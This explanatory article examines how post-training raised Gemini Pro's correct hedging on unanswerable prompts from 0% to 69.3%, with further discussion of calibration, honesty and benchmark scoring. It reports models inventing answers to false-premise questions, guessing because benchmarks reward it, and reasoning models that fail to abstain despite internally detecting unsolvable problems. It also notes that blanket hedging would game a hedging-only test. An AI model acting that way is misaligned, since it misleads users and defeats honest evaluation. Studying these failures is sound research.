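# Hedging on unanswerable questions in the Gemini 1.0 report: how post-training changed Gemini Pro

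## What does it mean for a language model to hedge on an unanswerable question?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Some prompts have no correct direct answer. A user may ask how big a tiger's eggs are, or ask for a name that the attached document never mentions. Models often invent an answer to such prompts and state it as fluently as a true one, an error researchers call hallucination. In *Gemini*, Google's December 2023 technical report on its Gemini 1.0 models, hedging means avoiding this error by acknowledging that the model cannot give an answer. Google reported that Gemini Pro, the mid-sized model, hedged correctly on 69.3% of a set of such prompts after the last stage of its training, against 0% for a version trained without the part aimed at factual accuracy.

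### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first pretrained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues whatever text it is given, and nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. This further training is called post-training, and it covers everything developers do after pretraining to shape how a model responds. Google's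 2023 report calls it instruction tuning.

A pretrained model does no better when the question has no answer. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, asked several large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. OPT, a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered yes. Bloom, about the same size, answered that tigers' eggs were smaller, and Jurassic-1 answered that the two were equal. All three answered correctly when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, so the errors did not come from missing knowledge. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is the training text, where questions with false premises rarely appear. A size usually follows a question about size, and a model that has learned to continue text in the usual way supplies one.

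Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is commonly the first step of post-training. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the response they want, and train the model to predict those responses piece by piece. For example, they might pair the tiger question with the reply "Tigers do not lay eggs; they give birth to live young." After training on enough pairs like this, the model becomes more likely to correct false premises in new questions.

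Hu and colleagues had twenty people write 2,365 questions with false premises, each with an explanation and a lightly edited version whose premise was true. Training on only 256 of the false-premise questions let models with more than a billion parameters tell the two kinds apart over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A question-answering model called MACAW, which had answered "Yes" to the tiger question, replied after this training that tigers don't lay eggs and chickens do. A model trained on rebuttals may start to rebut ordinary questions too, but mixing some ordinary questions back into the training largely prevented this. The model then caught 86.7% of the false-premise questions and wrongly rebutted only 1.4% of the general ones.

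While SFT gives the model a response to copy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between responses. People pick the best of two or more replies to the same prompt, and developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred replies higher. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the tiger case, a rater would see one reply comparing egg sizes and another pointing out that there are no eggs. If raters keep choosing the correction, the reward model learns to score corrections highly, even on questions no rater has seen, and the language model becomes more likely to write them. Lambert points out that RLHF scores each response as a whole and also gives the model examples of what to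 avoid.

Researchers can build the comparisons without a human choosing the preferred reply each time. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) took questions that its model had answered wrongly and made "I don't know" the preferred reply and the model's wrong answer the rejected one. It trained a reward model on such pairs and then optimized the language model against that reward model.

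SFT and RLHF teach a model to hedge only if the examples or the scores favor hedging, and the usual incentives favor guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nearly all give credit for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so developers who tune for the score encourage guessing. With a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Google trained Gemini's reward model on a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, so the final model's readiness to hedge presumably depended in part on those weights.

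### What makes a prompt unanswerable

Google names two kinds of unanswerable prompt. One is the question with a false premise, which assumes something untrue. An example from Hu and colleagues is "How many eyes does the sun have?", which assumes that the sun has eyes. "Does the sun have eyes?" doesn't assume this, so it can be answered with "no".

The other kind is a question about a supplied text that does not contain the answer. The question may be sensible, and an encyclopedia may even answer it, but it is unanswerable here because the user has asked the model to work from the supplied text. The table gives an example of each kind, with a birthday question for contrast. The library passage and the replies are invented, except for the date in the birthday reply.

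| Prompt | Fabricated answer | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| **False premise:** "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" | "Mark Zuckerberg started Google in 1998." | "Zuckerberg did not start Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded it, in 1998." |
| **Answer not in the text:** a passage says that a town library opened in 1931 and moved in 1987; the user asks who designed the first building | "Thomas Reed, a local architect, designed it." | "The passage says when the library opened but does not name an architect." |
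| **Answerable, but the model lacks the fact:** "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" | "3 July." | "I don't know." |

The birthday example comes from Kalai and colleagues, who told the language model DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave three different dates, but all were wrong, and the correct date is in autumn.

The question about Kalai's birthday differs from the one about the tiger's eggs because it has an answer, and a model that has learned the date should give it. The right reply therefore depends on what the model has learned, whereas no model should give a size for a tiger's egg. A model also cannot work out one birthday from others, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts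 wrong. Google's report also separates the two problems, treating fact-seeking questions without a source text as "closed-book response generation" and reserving the word "hedging" for unanswerable prompts.

A question can be unanswerable because it leaves out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes questions that nobody can yet answer, questions of taste, and questions about events too recent for the model's training. The paper uses "abstention" for the right response to all of these, meaning any reply that holds back from a direct answer, whether by admitting ignorance, adding caveats or answering only part of the question. Google's list of unanswerable prompts ends with "and so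 forth", so its test set may well contain some of these other kinds. Refusing a dangerous request is different because an answer usually exists and the developer does not want the model to give it.

### Other uses of the word "hedging"

Later benchmarks also use "hedging" for behavior that can be a fault. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, defines the "hedging rate" as the percentage of questions that a model does not attempt. One of its tests has 2,104 questions to be answered from memory, and human annotators confirmed that Wikipedia supports an answer to every one, so a model that hedges there is passing up a question that has an answer. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, hedged on 67.6% of the questions and got only 16.0% right. Gemini Pro's rate in 2023 was similar, at 69.3%, but every hedge counted on Google's earlier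 test was the correct response.

Passing on a question can still be sensible when the alternative is a bad guess. On the same test, OpenAI's o3 answered nearly every question and got 57.0% of all questions right. GPT-5 left 13.3% unattempted and got slightly fewer right overall (55.7%), but it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3. Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

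In everyday English, hedging usually means softening a claim with words such as "I think" or "probably". Factuality tests may not count that as hedging. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, gives its grader an example reply that names Barack Obama's daughters correctly but adds that the speaker is not sure and would have to double check. The grader is to mark this reply as correct, and to mark a reply as not attempted if it offers several candidates without settling on one.

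Softening words are also a poor guide to how sure a model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and counting the new answers that contradicted the sentence. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the confidence behind a given phrase varied between kinds of task, and different phrases often reflected similar confidence.

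### Honesty and calibration

Hedging well is different from being honest or well calibrated. In the narrow sense, a model is honest when what it states matches what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Whether a machine has beliefs is contested, so for practical purposes the researchers ask the model neutrally several times and treat a consistent answer as its belief. On this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but not dishonest. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has a wider idea of honesty that includes acknowledging a lack of knowledge when it matters. A good hedge would count toward honesty in this wider sense. In the narrower sense, an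 invented egg size is a hallucination, and it would be a lie only if the model intended to mislead.

Calibration is about confidence, and it takes many answers to judge. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence each, about 80 of them should be right. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) puts the condition formally: for every level of confidence q,

P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q.

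A calibrated model's confidence must match its accuracy at every confidence level, not just on average. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and another 100 at 60%, and 70 in each group turn out to be right. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, but it is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster. Rain should fall on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and it is not enough for the average forecast to match the share of rainy days over the year. A more accurate model is also not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that neural networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but were no longer as well calibrated as earlier ones.

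A model could therefore hedge very well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it hedges on all 100 prompts in an unanswerable set, then answers 100 ordinary questions with 95% confidence each time and gets 60 right. Its hedging is perfect, but its confidence on the ordinary questions is 35 percentage points too high. This can happen because a model can often recognize an unanswerable prompt from the prompt itself, for example from the odd pairing of tigers with eggs or the absence of any architect in the passage. Calibration requires the model to estimate how likely its own answers are to be right, and a set of only unanswerable prompts doesn't test that estimate.

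## What did the Gemini report compare, and what did it find?

The experiment compared two instruction-tuned versions of Gemini Pro. One was the model after the final stage of instruction tuning. Google described the other, the baseline, as "a version of instruction-tuned Gemini Pro model without any factuality-focused adaptation". The baseline had therefore already learned to answer users when it scored 0% on hedging, and the rise to 69.3% shows the effect of further training aimed at factual accuracy.

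The baseline that scored 0% was a model with ordinary post-training, and its score rose only after Google trained it to hedge on unanswerable questions. Mistaking that baseline for the pretrained model would suggest nearly the opposite lesson, that post-training in general teaches a model to hedge. How the pretrained model would have scored is unknown. If it had hedged correctly on 10% of the prompts, for example, ordinary instruction tuning would have made hedging worse before the factuality training made it better.

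### How Google trained the model to hedge

Gemini's instruction tuning combined SFT and RLHF. Google chose the proportions of the training data by trying out different mixtures on smaller models, and found that the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Its reward model was "multi-headed", which usually means one network with a separate output for each thing it scores. The weighted sum of its scores has the form

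total reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × factuality + w₃ × safety.

Suppose a reply that invents a size for a tiger's egg scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for factuality, a reply explaining that tigers don't lay eggs scores 0.5 and 0.9, and both are equally safe. The second reply scores 0.4 lower on helpfulness and 0.8 higher on factuality, so its total is higher only if the factuality weight, w₂, is more than half the helpfulness weight, w₁. These scores are made up, and Google did not publish its weights.

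The reward model's training data also included examples where "I cannot help with that" was preferred for safety reasons, balanced against examples of helpful responses. If the baseline also had this safety training, it had already learned to decline some requests, but this did not help it on the unanswerable prompts.

To improve factuality, Google trained the model to do three things: stay faithful to a source supplied in the prompt, avoid inventing facts when there is no source, and hedge when the prompt is unanswerable. It built SFT datasets for these behaviors and then applied RLHF. The report gives neither the size of the datasets nor the separate effects of SFT and RLHF. It also doesn't state that the two versions of Gemini Pro were otherwise identical. The factuality training is the obvious explanation for the gain, but other changes in the final stage may have contributed.

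The model could not use tools or look anything up during these tests. When a question concerned a document, the prompt included the text. To catch a false premise about tigers, the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

### The three test sets

Google built a separate test set for each behavior. The factuality set consists mainly of fact-seeking prompts with no source text. Google's examples range from "Who is the prime minister of India?" to a request for a 500-word speech in favor of renewable energy. Human annotators fact-checked every response, and the score is the percentage they judged inaccurate.

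Human annotators also rated the attribution set, using a measure called AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources). In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement s as attributable to a source P if a reader would agree that "According to P, s". In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The rater reads this in context as a claim about Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports the claim, even if it doesn't include his age.

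In an AIS rating, annotators first see the response without the source and decide whether they can understand it. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the response. A response fails if even one detail is unsupported or if its wording misrepresents the source. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each example and took the majority view, but Google does not say how many it used. AIS does not assess whether the source is right, so an accurate summary of a mistaken article passes.

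Google scored the hedging set automatically, without human raters, and says only that the setup measures whether the models "hedge accurately". The judge could be a search for certain phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice affects what counts as a hedge. Google's definition of hedging requires the model to acknowledge that it cannot answer. A judge that applied this definition literally would fail a reply that Page and Brin, not Zuckerberg, founded Google, even though the reply corrects the false premise and helps the user.

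### The figures and their revision

Google later revised some of the figures. The table gives both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Google reported them.

| Measure | Version of the report | Without factuality-focused adaptation | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate responses | December 2023 | 7.9% (7–9%) | 3.4% (2.8–4.1%) |
| Inaccurate responses | Revised | 6.7% (5.8–7.8%) | 3.8% (3.1–4.8%) |
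| Attribution (AIS) | December 2023 | 40.2% (37.9–42.4%) | 59.7% (57.2–61.9%) |
| Attribution (AIS) | Revised | 40.2% (37.9–42.5%) | 60.0% (57.6–62.1%) |
| Hedging accuracy | December 2023 | 0% | 69.3% |
| Hedging accuracy | Revised | 0% | 69.3% |

For inaccuracy and attribution, the intervals before and after the factuality training do not overlap in either version, so both improvements are larger than sampling error would explain, though much smaller than the change in hedging. Google wrote that attribution accuracy rose "by 50%", which is a relative increase. In the December version, the gain was 19.5 percentage points, and about four in ten responses still failed. That December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the factuality measures had been "all that successful", though he allowed that he might be misreading the numbers.

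Google published the report on 6 December 2023, when it announced the models, and posted it on a preprint server on 19 December with the same figures. A rewritten version followed in 2024. The copy now on Google's website has a 2025 copyright date and the revised table. The rewrite calls the model Gemini API Pro and moves the factuality results from the section on responsible deployment to the section on benchmark performance.

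The rewrite also makes it easier to mistake the baseline for the pretrained model. The December text described the baseline as "a version of instruction-tuned Gemini Pro model", but Google now calls it only "a version without any factuality-focused adaptation". The caption changed from "impact of instruction-tuning" to "impact of post-training", so someone who reads only the caption could easily conclude that the 0% came from a model with no post-training. The December caption was already too broad, but the sentence above the table made clear that the baseline was instruction-tuned. The baseline probably did not change, since its attribution and hedging scores are the same in both versions.

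Google did not explain why the inaccuracy figures changed, but the revised figures may come from a different round of ratings. Confidence intervals widen as the number of rated responses falls. If Google used the standard formula for a percentage, the December interval for the finished model implies about 3,000 rated responses and the revised one about 1,900. The old and new intervals overlap, so the two versions do not contradict each other.

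In the revised report, Google still writes that the rate of inaccuracy "is halved", but the new figures show a fall of about 43%, from 6.7% to 3.8%. The December figures showed a fall of 57%. A true halving is within the margin of error but no longer the best estimate.

### How precise is the 69.3%?

Google gave no confidence interval for hedging and did not report the number of prompts. The likely sampling error can still be worked out for different sizes of test set. If the judge passes or fails each of n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

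1.96 × √(0.693 × 0.307 / n).

The margin of error is 9 percentage points either way with 100 prompts and 4 with 500. If each prompt was scored pass or fail, the set had at least 75 prompts, because that is the smallest number for which a score can round to 69.3% (52 passes). With 75 prompts, the margin would be a little over 10 points.

A model that passes none of 100 prompts could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. Even so, with 100 prompts, the lower rate would be at most about 3% and the higher at least about 60%. Many of the prompts might share a template, which would make the set less informative than its size suggests. But even if it held no more information than 20 independent prompts, the margin would be about 20 points, far too small for chance to explain the gap.

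The choice of prompts could have affected the 69.3% score. Google does not say what share of the prompts were false-premise questions and what share were questions about a supplied text. A model may be much better at one kind than the other, since knowing that tigers give birth to live young is a different task from noticing that a passage never mentions an architect. If the set was split evenly, 69.3% could mean 95% on one kind and about 44% on the other. The same model would then get a different overall score on a set with a different split.

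The judge is another source of error, and Google did not report how often its ratings matched those of human raters. If it missed one good hedge in ten and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be 77%. It could also pass replies that it should fail. "I can't be certain, but a tiger's egg is about 10 centimeters long" gives an invented answer, but it might satisfy a judge that relies on cautious phrases. The judge did not make this mistake with the baseline, which scored 0%, but a model trained to hedge may produce more of these mixed replies.

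Google reported no control results on answerable prompts, so a model that hedged on everything would have scored 100%. It also gave no hedging results for Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time.

### Why exactly 0%?

A score of exactly zero is unusual for a model that already follows instructions, and Google did not explain it. The developers may have built the set from prompts on which an earlier version had failed. Google calls all three collections "challenge sets", which would fit this explanation. Developers often collect a model's failures to fix them, and a baseline tested only on its own failures necessarily scores zero. The 69.3% would then be the share of known failures that the training fixed, and the baseline might well have hedged on some unanswerable prompts outside the set.

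The scoring rule could have the same effect. Suppose the model learned from the SFT examples to begin its hedges with a standard phrase, and the judge looked for that phrase. The baseline might have received no credit for correcting some false premises in different words. Part of the gain would then come from learning the expected wording.

The baseline may also have answered every prompt as if it had an answer, perhaps because earlier tuning rewarded direct, helpful replies so consistently that it never hedged. This explanation would make the strongest case that ordinary instruction tuning is not enough. Rounding may also have played a small part, since the December table gives the finished model's score to two decimal places (69.30%) but the baseline's as a plain 0%. If Google released the baseline's replies, readers could tell which explanation is right.

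### A test used during development

Google probably also used the hedging set to develop the model. It distinguished "development evaluations", which its Gemini team designed or took from academic benchmarks, from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team ran for governance and review. Google used development evaluations for "hill-climbing", which means testing a model repeatedly during training and keeping the changes that raise the score. The hedging figures appear in the section on mitigations, where Google directed readers for a sample of development results. Google kept the assurance datasets strictly held out and gave the developers only high-level findings.

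Repeated testing can inflate a score even if the developers never train on the test prompts. If they chose the best scorer on 100 prompts from 20 equally good versions of the model, luck alone could put its score up to about 9 points above its true level. That is a small part of a 69-point rise, but developers can also use test results to decide what to teach. Google describes repeating its evaluations after each round of fixes, so if the model kept failing on questions about names missing from a passage, for example, the team could have written more training examples of that kind. The score would then rise faster on the test set than on the unanswerable questions that users ask. Google published no hedging result from a held-out assurance test that would show how large the difference was.

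## Does more hedging mean better calibration or more honesty?

When a user asks how big a tiger's eggs are, it is better to point out that tigers lay no eggs than to give a size in centimeters, which leaves the user with a false belief. Google's factuality training led Gemini Pro to hedge far more often on unanswerable prompts, and the share of inaccurate responses to factual questions also fell. The hedging score alone doesn't show that the model became better calibrated or more honest, because a model can raise that score by hedging more often on every kind of question.

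### Two models with the same hedging score

Suppose two models each receive 100 unanswerable prompts and 100 answerable ones. Model A hedges on 69 of the unanswerable prompts and 5 of the answerable ones, while Model B hedges on 69 of each. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable prompts on which a model abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable prompts.

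| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on 100 unanswerable prompts | 69 | 69 |
| Hedges on 100 answerable prompts | 5 | 69 |
| Abstention recall | 69/100 = 69% | 69/100 = 69% |
| Abstention precision | 69/74 = 93% | 69/138 = 50% |

A test with only unanswerable prompts, like Google's, gives both models the same score. But Model B hedges equally often whether or not a question has an answer, so users can't tell from its hedges which questions are answerable.

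Precision also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. When most questions have answers, even a low rate of needless hedging can lower precision substantially. If 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, then in 1,000 questions Model A hedges correctly on about 35 and needlessly on about 48. Its precision falls to 42%, and Model B's falls to 5%.

Tests that include answerable questions can show whether a model abstains too often. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never invented an answer when instructed to abstain if necessary, but they also abstained on 10% of the answerable questions. The paper's other test could not detect unnecessary abstention, because all 100 of its questions called for abstention.

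The fall in inaccurate responses does not show which model Gemini Pro resembled. A reply that declines to answer makes no factual claim, so Google's annotators presumably did not mark it as inaccurate. A model that declined 57% of questions at random would cut its rate of inaccurate responses from 7.9% to 3.4%, the fall that Google first reported, without learning anything about which answers were wrong. A model could get the same result by declining only 4.5% of questions, if it would have got all of them wrong. It could also answer more questions correctly. Google did not report how many answerable questions Gemini Pro declined.

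Later evidence suggests that Gemini Pro was closer to Model A. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) tested Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra and two OpenAI models on factual questions. When simply told to answer in one sentence, the models left about 1% of the questions unanswered. If that is an average over the five models, Gemini Pro's rate cannot have been far above 5%. The version tested may differ from the one in Google's table, and the questions were different, but the results gave no sign that Gemini Pro declines half of the questions it is asked.

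### Why a hedging rate cannot be converted into a calibration score

To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out. A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into M bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

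ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. The model described earlier got 70 of 100 answers right at 80% confidence and 70 of 100 at 60%. Each gap is 10 percentage points, so the ECE is also 10 points.

Google recorded whether each reply hedged but reported no confidence scores, so calculating calibration error requires assuming them. If a hedge counts as 0% confidence and a direct answer as 100%, Gemini Pro's ECE on the hedging set is 30.7%. This is just 100% minus the hedging score, because every direct answer to an unanswerable prompt is wrong. A model that hedged on everything would therefore appear perfectly calibrated. Google's results also don't support assigning full confidence to every direct answer.

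Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, from a stated figure such as "I am 80% sure", or from behavior such as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

A well-calibrated model can still be bad at choosing when to hedge. A model that gets 70% of questions right and is 70% confident in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, it cannot use that confidence to decide which ones to hedge.

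### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained version was significantly less so. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice exams on average, so the drop in calibration was not simply due to lost knowledge. Although post-training hurt calibration on MMLU, it brought large gains on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

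Multiple-choice letters are a narrow case, because most users want an answer in words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in open-ended answers. They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies meant Paris, for example, the confidence was 70%. They then checked whether the most common answer was right.

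Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such evaluations on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but they became underconfident on math when they reasoned step by step. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were too confident.

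To see which part of post-training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

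Nakkiran and colleagues trace the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a pretrained model assigns 70% probability to its answers on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining pushes it toward calibration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of objective.

Rewarding correct answers, by contrast, can make a model's measured confidence too high. Suppose answer X has a 60% chance of being right and answer Y has a 40% chance. A model that gives each answer at those rates will be right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts. If it always gives X, it will be right 60% of the time, so training favors always giving X. All 50 sampled replies would then agree, and the measured confidence would be 100% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

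Other researchers have found that SFT alone can harm calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU and found that the tuned versions were overconfident, regardless of the tuning data. When they fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models using SFT on a single instruction dataset, calibration also got worse. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied.

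Label smoothing avoided part of the damage, reducing the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. In this method, the training target gives the right next word slightly less than 100% probability and spreads the rest over the other words. It helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much more than the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions.

The results on SFT may disagree because the tests measured confidence differently, one by letter probabilities on a multiple-choice exam and the other by agreement among 50 free answers. The evidence against preference training is more consistent. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the calibration of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters through pretraining, SFT and DPO. The model was markedly overconfident after DPO, and further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration reduced the overconfidence.

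Reinforcement learning does not always make calibration much worse, and some rewards can improve it. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models on questions with known answers and measured their ECE on four datasets. A reward for correctness alone raised the Llama model's average ECE from 17.3% to 18.6% and hardly changed the other two. The researchers then added a reward that compared several answers to the same question, giving a correct answer more if it agreed with the others and a wrong answer more if it disagreed. With this addition, average ECE was 10.8% for Llama, 11.1% for Qwen and 13.0% for Mistral, each well below the starting model's figure.

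Post-training can therefore improve hedging while worsening calibration. Suppose a model hedges on none of 100 unanswerable prompts and answers 100 ordinary questions with 70% confidence, getting 70 right. SFT on false-premise examples teaches it to hedge on 69 of the unanswerable prompts. Preference training also shifts more probability to its most likely answer to each ordinary question, which raises its confidence to 95% but its accuracy only to 72%. Its hedging score rises from 0% to 69%, and its ECE on the ordinary questions rises from 0 to 23 points.

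We don't know whether this happened to Gemini Pro, because Google reported only its hedging and factuality scores. Developers still rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked reports on nine recent models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, and found none that gave a calibration score.

### How scoring rewards guessing or hedging

On most benchmarks, "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The rule also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail or asking the user to clarify.

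Google's hedging test has the opposite bias because it gives credit only for hedging. Adding a Model C that never hedges shows how the scoring rule affects the ranking. Suppose that, on the 100 answerable questions, Model A gets 85 right and 10 wrong, Model B gets 28 right and 3 wrong, and Model C gets 88 right and 12 wrong. Any direct answer to an unanswerable prompt also counts as wrong, and a hedge scores zero except on the hedging test.

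| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 28 | 88 |
| Wrong answers | 41 | 34 | 112 |
| Hedges | 74 | 138 | 0 |
| Score on the hedging test | 69% | 69% | 0% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 85 | 28 | 88 |
| Score with one point off per error | 44 | −6 | −24 |

With no penalty, Model C comes first even though more than half of its answers are wrong. With a one-point penalty, Model A wins easily. The penalty also makes calibration useful, because answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so deciding well when to answer requires a good estimate of that probability.

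### Does a hedge reflect what the model represents?

To be honest in the narrow sense, a reply must match what the model treats as true. Hu and colleagues' pretrained models accepted the premise that tigers lay eggs when a question assumed it, even though they rejected it when asked directly. Training such a model to point out the false premise makes its reply match its direct answer. This is the best reason to count better hedging as a gain in honesty.

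A model might instead learn to open cautiously when a question is oddly worded, regardless of what it would say about tigers in another conversation. Google could have tested for this by asking the model about each false premise directly and comparing its answers with its hedges, but the company reported no such comparison.

Yona and colleagues tested a related question: whether words such as "I think" match a model's own confidence. They measured confidence by asking each question again, as Liu and Cohan later did. If 8 of 20 new answers contradicted the original, the model's confidence was 60%. They used Gemini Ultra to judge how decisive the original wording was, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

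faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|,

where the average is over the claims in a reply. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so at 60% confidence its faithfulness is 0.6. If the model softens the claim until its decisiveness is 0.6, its faithfulness is 1. The measure penalizes needless caution as well as bluffing, and it does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

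Yona and colleagues averaged each model's faithfulness over all levels of confidence, weighted equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. With a plain prompt, none of the five models expressed any uncertainty in words. Gemini Pro scored 0.53 on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, and 0.54 on Natural Questions, which comes from real users' queries. When the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain, it scored 0.57 and 0.56. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, the highest score in the study, but even in the best cases the link between wording and confidence was weak, and models sometimes hedged when they were confident and didn't hedge when they were uncertain.

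These scores show that Gemini Pro's wording was a poor guide to its confidence on ordinary questions. Liu and Cohan found a similar mismatch between wording and confidence. The scores exclude questions that a model declined to answer, so they do not show that Gemini Pro's hedges on unanswerable prompts were insincere.

Training a model to state its confidence does not necessarily solve the problem. Yu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained to give a confidence score with each answer gave different scores when it worded the same answer differently. They also describe two recent methods, FUT and RLMF, that train a model's stated confidence or hedges to match how consistently it answers. That match is closer to what Yona and colleagues measured, but a model that consistently repeats a mistake would still learn to state it confidently.

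A model can also fail to hedge when it has the information it needs to do so. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models math problems that had no solution as written. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation, ⊗. The researchers told the models in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. On the rest, they invented the missing details or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

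The researchers interrupted the models during these failures and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept reasoning without reaching an answer, it could correctly abstain at one of these interruptions. Many of the models could also explain what was wrong with the problem. Liu and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were more than 80% accurate.

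A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when choosing a reply. When Liu and colleagues monitored these internal signals and prompted the models to abstain, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two percentage points for both. The models already had much of the information they needed to abstain, and using it differently produced many more correct hedges.

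## Has the same effect been found in other models?

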